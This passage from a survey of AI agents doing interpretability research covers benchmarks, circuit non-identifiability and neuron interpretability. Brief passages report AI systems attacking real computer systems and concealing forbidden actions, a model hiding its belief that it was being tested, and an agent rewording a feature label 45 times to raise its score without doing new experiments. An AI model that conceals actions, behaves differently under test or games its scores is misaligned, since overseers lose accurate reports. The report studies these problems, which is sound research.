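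HYVE tested this hypothesis with activation patching. It replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, and then did the reverse. If the hypothesis was right, the rest of the network should treat the "x" as a different letter and the other letter as an "x". The two patches produced 97 and 99 per cent of the full effect, so HYVE accepted the hypothesis.

HYVE rejects a hypothesis if a test contradicts it or gives an ambiguous result, then includes it in the prompt for the next round. The new hypothesis has to address why the old one failed. HYVE allows three hypotheses for each component and keeps the last as a tentative answer if none passes. It sees the list of role tags only after finishing all the components, so the tags cannot limit which hypotheses it considers. Finally, it writes a description of each component and of the whole task.

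The attention head was harder to explain. In one description, HYVE correctly said that the head combines information from earlier positions into a running fraction, but added that it attends mainly to the positions with an "x". If it did, a simple average would give the wrong fraction. After "c x a", for example, giving the "x" twice the weight of the other letters would produce 2/4 instead of 1/3. In one plan for testing the head, HYVE proposed replacing its output with its average output and measuring the damage. That can show whether the network needs the head, but not how the head distributes its attention.

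### What the scores measure

Two language models gave each written description one point if it was correct, half a point if it was partly correct and zero if it was wrong. Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores. People who marked a sample of the descriptions largely agreed with the resulting scores.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
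| Correct role tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description of the component (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role tags are easier to guess than they look. Every attention head in the benchmark is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP is an indicator, a mapper or a combiner. Someone who knew how common each tag is could get 64 per cent right without running the network, by calling every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper. HYVE did not have this information, but the 64 per cent baseline makes 79 per cent less impressive, and Qwen's 67 per cent is barely above it.

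An agent can also describe the task correctly without understanding the circuit. HYVE sees examples of the task, and its instructions tell it to trust them if they conflict with the mechanism it has inferred. Anyone who saw that "c x a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3 might guess the rule. The written descriptions of components are therefore the best measure of whether HYVE has explained the network. Even the strongest models earned less than 60 per cent of the available points on these descriptions.

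Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with the same language model and context as HYVE but without the fixed stages. On 31 of the circuits, it identified the task exactly as often as HYVE did. But it made a causal intervention in only 15 of those 31 cases. It relied on observation in another 12, and inferred the task from the examples without loading the network in the other four. HYVE scored higher on role tags and on descriptions of components.

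### Good hypotheses and weak tests

HYVE's failures came mostly after it formed a hypothesis. On a sample of 17 components, one of the researchers rated how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each averaged 1.94 out of 2, and Qwen averaged 1.41. Two people then rated whether the planned experiment would test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 scored 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The raters often disagreed about the plans, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

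For instance, an agent studying a circuit that detects spam keywords proposed that an MLP in the circuit recognises spam by combining information from earlier tokens. The agent planned to alter the MLP's activity at the spam words and check whether performance dropped. But performance would also drop if the MLP recognised each keyword by itself, which was its actual role, so the experiment could not distinguish the two explanations.

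GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but often could not run them, because nearly half of its code failed. Common causes were arrays of the wrong shape and misuse of the patching library. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments tested less. Better software tools might therefore help GPT-5.4 more than Claude.

Khan and colleagues also removed the validation stage, so that HYVE submitted its first hypothesis untested. The description score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 for Claude, from 0.59 to 0.53 for Gemini, and by only 0.01 for the other two models. Most of the score therefore came from observation and a good first guess. These drops may understate the value of validation, because on a network without a known answer, only validation can show that a plausible guess is wrong.

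### Adding three numbers

The planted circuits are small and neat, so Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta that nobody had trained to follow a program. The model can complete sums of the form "A+B+C=", and earlier research had found a small set of components sufficient for this. Khan and colleagues chose ten components to explain and worked out their roles by hand, using ablation and patching on 99 sums that the model always gets right.

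Some attention heads each carry one of the three numbers to the end of the text, where the model computes the answer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 19 per cent when the researchers switched off the main head for A, and to 37 per cent when they switched off the main head for B. Switching off the main head for C reduced accuracy only to 75 per cent, because the model has two backups for that number.

Claude's investigation of the weaker backup head shows why it helps to return refuted claims to the next round. The head attends mostly to C, so HYVE first proposed that it was a main route for C, but switching it off did not reduce accuracy. HYVE then proposed that the head was a backup, which would matter only if the other two heads for C were missing. When it switched off all three, accuracy fell well below the level with only the other two off. In the researchers' own version of this test, accuracy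 was 41 per cent without the other two heads and 12 per cent without all three.

Khan and colleagues had deliberately included four late components that appear to write the answer but have little effect when removed. One method for seeing what a component writes, the logit lens, converts its output directly into scores for the next token. By this measure, the last layer's MLP favours the correct answer more strongly than any other MLP, but switching it off reduces accuracy by only one percentage point.

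| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the planted circuits, often wrongly described such signals as causes. One circuit with ten components is too little evidence to judge which model is best in general, but it does show that success on small planted circuits does not always carry over to a network with backups and misleading signals. The reference answers could also contain mistakes. The evidence that the late MLPs are unnecessary comes largely from removing them one at a time, and the same kind of test had made the backup head for C look unnecessary.

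### One feature among 131,072

HYVE receives a list of components to explain, but an investigator may instead start with a concept and have to find the part of the network that represents it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 20 tasks of this kind. Each task names a concept, such as Portuguese, cats or tax filing, and a layer of the model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent must submit the feature that best represents the concept, out of the 131,072 features in a sparse autoencoder for that layer.

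The agent writes its own texts and can ask which features are most active on them, or how active certain candidates are. Claude Opus 5 used this well when searching for a cat feature. One candidate had an activation of 33 on a sentence about a cat, but it also had 44 on "copycat killer" and 25 on "catalytic converter", so it was responding to the letters c-a-t. Another candidate had 31 on the same sentence, 1 on "copycat killer" and 0 on "catalytic converter". Opus 5 chose the second candidate, which experts had also selected.

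Agents sometimes designed a good test but misread the result. Opus 5, looking for a Portuguese feature, compared the same passage in three languages and submitted a feature that was more active on the English version (4.5) than on the Portuguese (3.8). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for patients' symptoms, tested its candidate on a medical history it had written without symptoms. The feature's activation was 70, but GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible and submitted the feature.

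Tan and colleagues compare each submission with an expert reference feature on three scores. The rank score measures how prominent the feature is among all those active on texts about the concept:

rank score = 100 × 2r_expert / (r_agent + r_expert)

where r is the feature's average position when all 131,072 are sorted by activation. A feature as prominent as the expert's scores 100. The selectivity score depends on the probability P that a text about the concept activates the feature more than a control text does, with ties counting as half:

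selectivity = 100 × (2P − 1)

It is 100 if every text about the concept beats every control, and 0 if the feature does no better than chance. For the steering score, the evaluators steer the model with the feature while it answers 20 unrelated requests. A language model then rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in each answer. The score is

steering = 100 × (T_feature − T_control) / 4

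where T is the average rating. The control is either the unaltered model or the model with a random direction of the same length added, whichever has the higher rating. Selectivity and steering cannot fall below zero.

| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
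| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |

Kimi K3 had the highest selectivity of any agent and nearly matched the experts. A score of 92.9 means a text about the concept beats a control about 96 per cent of the time. The remaining gap may exist partly because Tan and colleagues chose the experts' features after checking them on the same texts they later used for scoring. More searching did not guarantee a better result. Kimi K3 had the highest average over the three scores, although it wrote only 39 texts per task and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115.

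### From correlation to control

The best agent scored little more than half as high as the experts on steering. Selectivity measures only a correlation, and it depends on the autoencoder's encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature. Steering instead uses the feature's decoder direction, and standard autoencoder training doesn't ensure that later layers will turn that direction into text about the concept.

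Tan and colleagues conclude that the agents lag in causal validation. But the agents could not validate anything causally, because their search tool only reported activations and steering took place after they had submitted their answers. The low scores therefore show how poorly a choice based on correlations can predict causal control, and leave open how well the same agents would do if they could steer the model as they searched.

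The lack of steering tests may not explain the whole gap, since the experts' features also came largely from comparing activations. At least one, the cat feature, was already a public example of steering. Opus 5 submitted the expert feature in 25 of its 60 runs. In another 27, it tested that feature but chose a different one, presumably because the activations seemed to support that choice.

A less prominent feature sometimes gives better control. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature with perfect selectivity but a rank score of only 4, because its average position was about 643, compared with 13 for the expert's feature. Its steering score was 89, slightly above the expert's 85. When asked, the steered model introduced itself in fluent Portuguese, and it generally continued to follow instructions.

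In the task about property listings, two features that agents chose had steering scores of 90 and 94, while the expert's feature scored only 39. But about a third of the model's answers were repetitive or incoherent with the first feature, and more than half were with the second. The steering score measures only how much of the concept appears, so a feature can score high while making the model nearly useless for the user's task.

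## Can several different mechanisms fit the same evidence?

Tan and colleagues compared each agent's answer with one expert feature, and Khan and colleagues compared it with one planted program. Both comparisons assume that a network has a single correct explanation. Other systems give reason to doubt this. Markov equivalent graphs fit the same passive observations, and Moore proved that after any finite experiment on a sealed machine, other machines could still have produced the same results. A very small neural network has neither problem, because a researcher can run it on every input and intervene on every part. One might therefore expect only one explanation to fit the evidence.

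In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this by enumerating the possible explanations of such networks. One network had learned exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output.

One of the two usual ways to explain a network is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts do, as Wang and colleagues did. To imitate this, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network by itself and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates. A reading is valid if, for each neuron, some threshold on its activity separates the cases where its assigned gate outputs 0 from those where it outputs 1.

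Other researchers, such as Geiger and colleagues, start with an algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR on every subset of neurons and kept the alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

| Part of the explanation | Alternatives in one network |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits compute XOR perfectly |
| What the circuit's neurons compute | 536 readings per circuit on average, 45,543 in total |
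| The algorithm | both of the algorithms tried align perfectly |
| The algorithm's location | 159 alignments for the two algorithms |

### Two readings of the same neurons

One circuit in a second XOR network of the same size has 24 valid readings. Two of them differ on a pair of neurons in the first hidden layer, here called P and Q. The thresholds that Méloux and colleagues list imply the following activity levels.

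| Inputs | Activity of P | Activity of Q | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | above 0.321 | above 0.693 | P = 1, Q = 1 | P = 1, Q = 1 |
| one is 1 | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 | P = 1, Q = 0 | P = 0, Q = 1 |
| both 1 | below −0.003 | below 0.230 | P = 0, Q = 0 | P = 0, Q = 0 |

In Reading 1, P's threshold is −0.003, so P is on unless both inputs are 1. Q's threshold is 0.693, so Q is on only when both inputs are 0. A neuron in the next layer turns off only when P is on and Q is off, and the output is the opposite of that neuron. Reading 2 moves both thresholds, so P is on only when both inputs are 0, and Q is on unless both are 1. The next neuron then turns off only when Q is on and P is off. Both readings give XOR for all four inputs, but their descriptions of what P computes are incompatible.

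An intervention could distinguish the two readings. Suppose we run the network with both inputs at 0, but set P to the value it has when one input is 1. In reading 1, P stays on, because "not both" is true in either case, and the output stays 0. In reading 2, P turns off while Q stays on, so the output becomes 1. These predictions conflict, so at least one reading must be wrong, but the test for valid readings does not include this swap.

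The table also suggests a third description. P and Q each have three levels of activity, and both become less active as the number of 1s rises. The first two readings disagree because each reduces these three levels to two.

The 24 readings fall into six groups of four. The readings in each group use the same thresholds and differ only on combinations of neuron values that no input produces. So there are six distinct accounts of what this circuit does on ordinary inputs, and the very large totals for other circuits probably include similar near-duplicates.

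Interchange interventions left far fewer possibilities in the same network. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four aligned perfectly, in twelve ways altogether. Two of the four differ from the other two only in that their intermediate values are negated, so there are two distinct algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other computes the correct answer and then needlessly checks that at least one input is 1. Even for the shorter algorithm, two different neurons can each be matched to "at least one input is 1".

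### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search with between two and five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one alignment. The search undercounted circuit readings because it skipped the densest circuits.

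Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because each neuron had more to compute. Language models might also have fewer explanations because they learn a huge number of tasks, but they are vastly larger, which might have the opposite effect. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues concede that their networks differ drastically from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

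### Different circuits for rare and common words

When a network has many valid circuits, comparing them can mislead a researcher. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their copying task, the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some other text, then "A B C" again, and should continue with "D".

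The researchers divided the models' vocabulary into four bands, from rare tokens to common ones, and added a control set that mixed tokens according to their frequency. They ran the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC three times on each set in each model, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. One might naturally conclude that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

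Three further tests counted against this. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one band also helped with tokens from the others. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. And when the researchers swapped internal activity between runs on rare and common tokens, the models could use either kind of activity in place of the other. Repeated searches on the same task within a single band also gave different circuits.

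The likely reason is redundancy. Where either of two connections would be enough, ACDC keeps only one, and a slight change in the inputs can change which one it keeps. Unlike the two readings of P, the two resulting circuits don't contradict each other, because two different sets of connections can each be enough to copy a token. A circuit becomes a false explanation only when someone adds that the model uses no other connections.

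The tests might have been too weak to detect different mechanisms. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules. With one cue, the model had to copy from the text, and with another, it had to ignore the text and answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six of these models, and the original tests detected the difference. The main result still does not rule out an accuracy advantage of less than about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, for a circuit on its own band. The study also did not look for specialisation among token positions or among features inside a component.

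The way researchers score a circuit can hide this problem. In many studies, researchers keep all of its components' outgoing connections when scoring it, including those the search had cut. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend scoring with only the selected connections. They also suggest running the search several times and trusting the connections that appear in most runs.

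### What would make one explanation better than another?

Murphy dealt with a similar problem with enzymes by asking only for correct predictions. The equivalent in interpretability is to accept any explanation that predicts how the network behaves, including under intervention. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute involving this standard. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a pathway the network does not ordinarily use, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still let researchers predict and control the network.

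This standard is demanding enough to reject at least one of the two readings of P, since they predict opposite results for the same swap. Two explanations that predict the same result for every possible intervention would be equally good for controlling the network, and a researcher could reasonably stop there. But actual tests cover only some interventions. Interchange accuracy, for example, tests only the neurons included in an explanation. In the second XOR network, each of the two locations for "at least one input is 1" leaves out a neuron that can change the answer, as tests of the other location show. Méloux and colleagues point out that the full theory of causal abstraction is stricter, because it requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states. Neither location meets that requirement. An explanation that included both neurons might, but it would be less tidy.

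Preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem either. The two readings of P are mirror images with the same number of gates, so neither is simpler. This preference would rule out the algorithm that checks its answer twice, but training does not guarantee an economical network, so the needless check might be there. GPT-2 small, for example, has heads that take over when the name movers are removed. A circuit without these heads is simpler, but it predicts far too much damage from removing the name movers. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation.

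Researchers can also restrict how an algorithm's variables may correspond to the network's activity. Some restriction is essential, as the tiny network for "A and B" from earlier in this report shows. Its two hidden values take four different pairs:

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | true |

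Consider a strange algorithm with the same answers:

V₁ := A

V₂ := true if A and B differ

output := V₁ and not V₂

The network only forms weighted sums and applies a threshold; it never compares A with B. But because each input gives a different pair, a researcher who may use any mapping can look up which inputs produced a pair, compare them, and declare that the pair represents V₂. To change V₂, the researcher inserts the pair that belongs to the input with the desired V₁ and V₂. This puts the network in an ordinary state, for which it already gives the right answer, so the strange algorithm has an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent even though the comparison takes place only in the mapping. In a layer that preserves the whole input, unrestricted mappings can make almost any algorithm that gives the right answers fit, so a perfect score provides no evidence about the mechanism.

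Allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations of the activations, blocks this trick. The four pairs of values for A and B form the corners of a parallelogram, with the two pairs where A and B differ at opposite corners and the two where they agree at the others. A linear quantity has the same average over both sets of opposite corners, so it cannot have one value when A and B agree and another when they differ. Linear mappings can still recover A and B separately, so the sensible algorithm no longer fails the six of 32 swaps it failed when each variable had to match one neuron. Fitting the mapping on some inputs and testing it on others is another safeguard, because a lookup table would be useless on the new inputs.

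Both safeguards have limits. A linear mapping will miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear form, and a sufficiently powerful mapping could learn the strange algorithm well enough to apply it to new inputs. Restricting the mappings also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The mappings that Méloux and colleagues allowed were fairly simple, and 159 of them still passed.

Some disagreements disappear when two explanations describe a system at different levels, like Ashby's electrical and mechanical diagrams of one radio set. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation. Even so, describing P and Q at a different level helps. If we say that each neuron has three levels, we no longer have to decide which is "neither" and which is "not both". But a finer description is not always available, and in a large model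 it may be too long to be useful.

A more modest approach is to compare each explanation with specific alternatives and report how strongly the evidence favours it. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that an explanation should have a stated uncertainty, like any statistical estimate. They note that common methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, so every explanation should at least do better than one obtained from a random network.

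### Are large networks tidy enough to explain?

These answers all assume that somebody can write the explanation down. Many researchers came to doubt this for large networks because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts using the same neurons. Researchers built sparse autoencoders largely to separate these concepts.

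In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata helped find some of it, worked on OpenAI's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and is now at the AI start-up Goodfire. He now thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

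His main argument about InceptionV1 is that ordinary design faults made its late layers hard to interpret. When he first studied its last layer, almost none of the neurons made sense. In a version with a better architecture but the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of space caused superposition, the small networks should have had the most tangled neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one had several.

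Cammarata's preliminary estimate for language models, based on Qwen3-32B, counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Of these, about 90 per cent have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The OpenAI project had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

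He warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. They also depend on a judgment that two jobs are related, and someone who looks long enough can find a connection between many pairs of concepts. Predictions give less room for this mistake. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a follow-up from Goodfire with Cammarata among its authors, had agents run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. The team then tested the descriptions in three ways:

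- A language model used them to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Activity simulated from the descriptions undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron, in the range where it is highly active.
- Agents used them to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text.

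The test of judgment is fairly easy because it uses random text, so a vague label such as "medicine" would often pass. Replacing the ablated activity gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether the description captures something the rest of the model uses. In another experiment, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity on each run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Strong activity therefore matters most, and the descriptions also cover it best. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

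*Media Monitor* also reports two objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who helped to develop interchange interventions, called it little more than a hunch and said that it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. In the XOR network, for example, it is easy to see what P and Q respond to, since their activity falls when more inputs are 1, yet people can still disagree about which algorithm they carry out.

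Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete explanation as its main goal ten months before Cammarata's essay. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field's useful results came from highly incomplete understanding, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. They also found it easy to fool themselves about progress. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how accurately these reconstructed a model's activity with few features. Reconstruction improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant for understanding the model.

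They learned more from tasks with a definite outcome. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They now choose a practical problem, find a task to measure their progress on it, and try simple methods first. They do not rule out that full reverse-engineering could succeed with more time, and they do not ask others to stop working on it. One commenter objected that choosing projects this way discourages open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories.

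The team was disappointed mostly with sparse autoencoders, which Cammarata thinks are unnecessary, so its disappointment doesn't count directly against him. He proposes studying the network's own neurons and having agents run the experiments at scale. But the team's demand applies to his descriptions of neurons too: they should help someone solve a practical problem better than simpler methods do. That is a harder test than predicting when a neuron will be active.

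Anthropic's team also aimed for years to understand networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The first reasons he gives are about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what a model is doing. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. They need to explain a particular event, which may not require a complete account of the network.

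One of the company's newer methods is meant to give answers of this kind. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed that it was being tested but did not say so. The descriptions cover what a model represents at one moment, not how it computed this or what it will do with it. As with the XOR circuits, two different descriptions might also allow equally good reconstructions. Training rewards only the reconstruction, so it would not favor the true description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods.

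## How can an explanation be checked when no answer key exists?

Most networks that people want to explain have no planted mechanism, so nobody can check an agent's answers against one the way Khan and colleagues checked HYVE's. One alternative is to compare the agent's answers with explanations human researchers have already published.

Haklay and colleagues did this for six published circuits. Two perform the indirect-object task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The largest, in LLaMA-7B, has 64 attention heads that track which object is in which box. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of each circuit's components and 20 example prompts. For each component, it repeatedly proposed a few hypotheses and chose experiments to test them, including activation patching. Claude then grouped the components by function. A judge, GPT-5, matched each explanation to one of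 the circuit's published descriptions.

The agent often agreed with the published work, but so did a one-shot system, in which Claude saw a fixed batch of results and answered immediately. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component, but did not consistently score higher. Haklay and colleagues object that the score does not measure the research process, even though only the agent could test and revise its ideas. That is true, but better research should eventually produce better explanations, and the scores showed no such improvement.

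The measure may be too coarse to detect them. For example, the published account of the circuit that completes a range of years with a later year has all the MLPs in one group and all the attention heads in another. Anyone could reproduce this grouping without an experiment by sorting the components by type.

### Published labels that hold only sometimes

An agent that disagrees with a published explanation may be right. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples of general text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of them. The label still captures a real tendency, and the head may follow it more closely on the sentences the earlier researchers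 studied. But an agent should not lose marks for doubting the label.

The published account of the box-tracking circuit has a similar problem. It describes 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the right object and copy it to the end of the text. In a test on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 gave the right object their highest attention more than half the time. One head did so in 17 per cent of cases, and its output favoured a wrong object from the prompt in 66 per cent. The group may still fetch the right object, because the heads' outputs add together. But an agent that accurately described that one head would disagree with the published label.

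Even an accurate published explanation may be only one of several that fit, as the XOR networks showed.

### Recall or reasoning?

Published answers may also be in the agent's training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect-object circuit without giving it tools or web access. It listed the heads by layer and number, and put at least 16 of the 18 heads under study in the right class. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

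Claude's earlier analysis had not made this obvious. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and some of its answers were wrong. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude said it did not know the published findings, but it still guessed a broadly similar algorithm from the circuit's name and one example prompt. A good guess like this can score as well as an explanation based on experiments.

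To find out how much Claude relied on its experiments, the team mixed noise into the results:

reported result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the system receives the real results, and at α = 1 it receives only shuffled ones. A system that answered purely from memory would do equally well at every value of α. Both the agent and the one-shot system got much worse when α rose above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain their performance.

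Below that level, the noise made little difference. This is harder to interpret, because the agent might have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern might have remained visible. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.9 of its attention, and shuffling moves that 0.9 to "store". At α = 0.7, the report shows about 0.27 for "Mary" and 0.63 for "store". On other prompts, the false peak would fall on other words, while the correct name would still get about 0.27. An agent that compared many prompts could find the pattern without relying on memory.

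Renumbering the heads within each layer would be a useful further test. The network's computation would stay the same, but a remembered fact about "head 9 in layer 9" would usually point to the wrong head. An agent could still guess what kinds of head the task requires.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should change the model's output very little. Some of a head's weights determine where it attends, and the others determine what it writes. The team swapped each set separately and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

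distance = ½ (√JSD from swapping where the heads attend + √JSD from swapping what they write)

A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores for five of the circuits. It omits the one for years, whose attention heads all belong to a single published group.

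| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored well above random ones every time, which is some evidence that both the test and the published groups are sound. In four of the circuits, higher-scoring runs also tended to agree more with the published groups, so a user could run an agent several times and keep the grouping with the best score. For the Pythia circuit, though, score and agreement were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.03).

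The swap test scores only the grouping, so an agent that sorted the heads correctly would get the same score even if its explanation of every group were false. Two heads might also seem interchangeable because neither matters much on the 40 examples used, or because backups compensate for the change. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

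### What explanation scores reward

For single features, researchers more often test whether an explanation predicts the feature's activity, as in OpenAI's work on GPT-2 XL. This needs no answer key either, because researchers can read the correct activations from the network. Delphi, a standard tool from the research group EleutherAI, writes a one-shot label, then has a language model predict from the label which sentences activate the feature ("detection") and which tokens do ("fuzzing").

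Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to improve on Delphi's labels. It could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, write texts designed to refute its hypothesis, and steer the model. They compared the agent with Delphi on 27 features of Gemma-2-2B, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to write and score the labels. Human interpretability researchers also wrote explanations, after testing prompts and steering the model. The average in the table includes a third measure, on which the agent, Delphi and the researchers did about equally well.

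| Author of the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

The agent only matched Delphi, and the human experts did much worse than both. One feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The human explanation listed all three phrases and scored 59 per cent on detection, while Delphi's label listed only "so far" and scored 97.5 per cent. For another feature, the human expert's explanation, that it anticipates a next word related to applications, scored 55 per cent. Delphi's label described only the input and scored 85.5 per cent.

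Parkhamchuk and Payne see this as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores, because many features have no clean one-sentence explanation. That may be true of some features, but it doesn't explain the result for "so far". The human explanation covers everything in Delphi's label, so a careful reader should have predicted the activations about as well with either one. The scoring model probably had trouble applying a longer description.

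A high score also doesn't guarantee a good label. The two researchers checked Delphi's labels for 50 features by hand and judged 19 inadequate. Seven of these features seemed better described by their effect on the model's output, which detection and fuzzing do not measure. The researchers used their own criteria, so other people might have rejected fewer labels.

The agent saw its scores while it worked and adapted to them. It had a steering tool for discovering effects on the output, but rarely used it because doing so did not raise the score. In one run, it reworded an explanation 45 times for a 2 per cent improvement, without running any more experiments. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several styles of explanation and keeping the highest-scoring one. To find out what a feature does, it would be safer to hide the final score from the agent and test its explanation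 on new texts and interventions.

### Checking the code behind a claim

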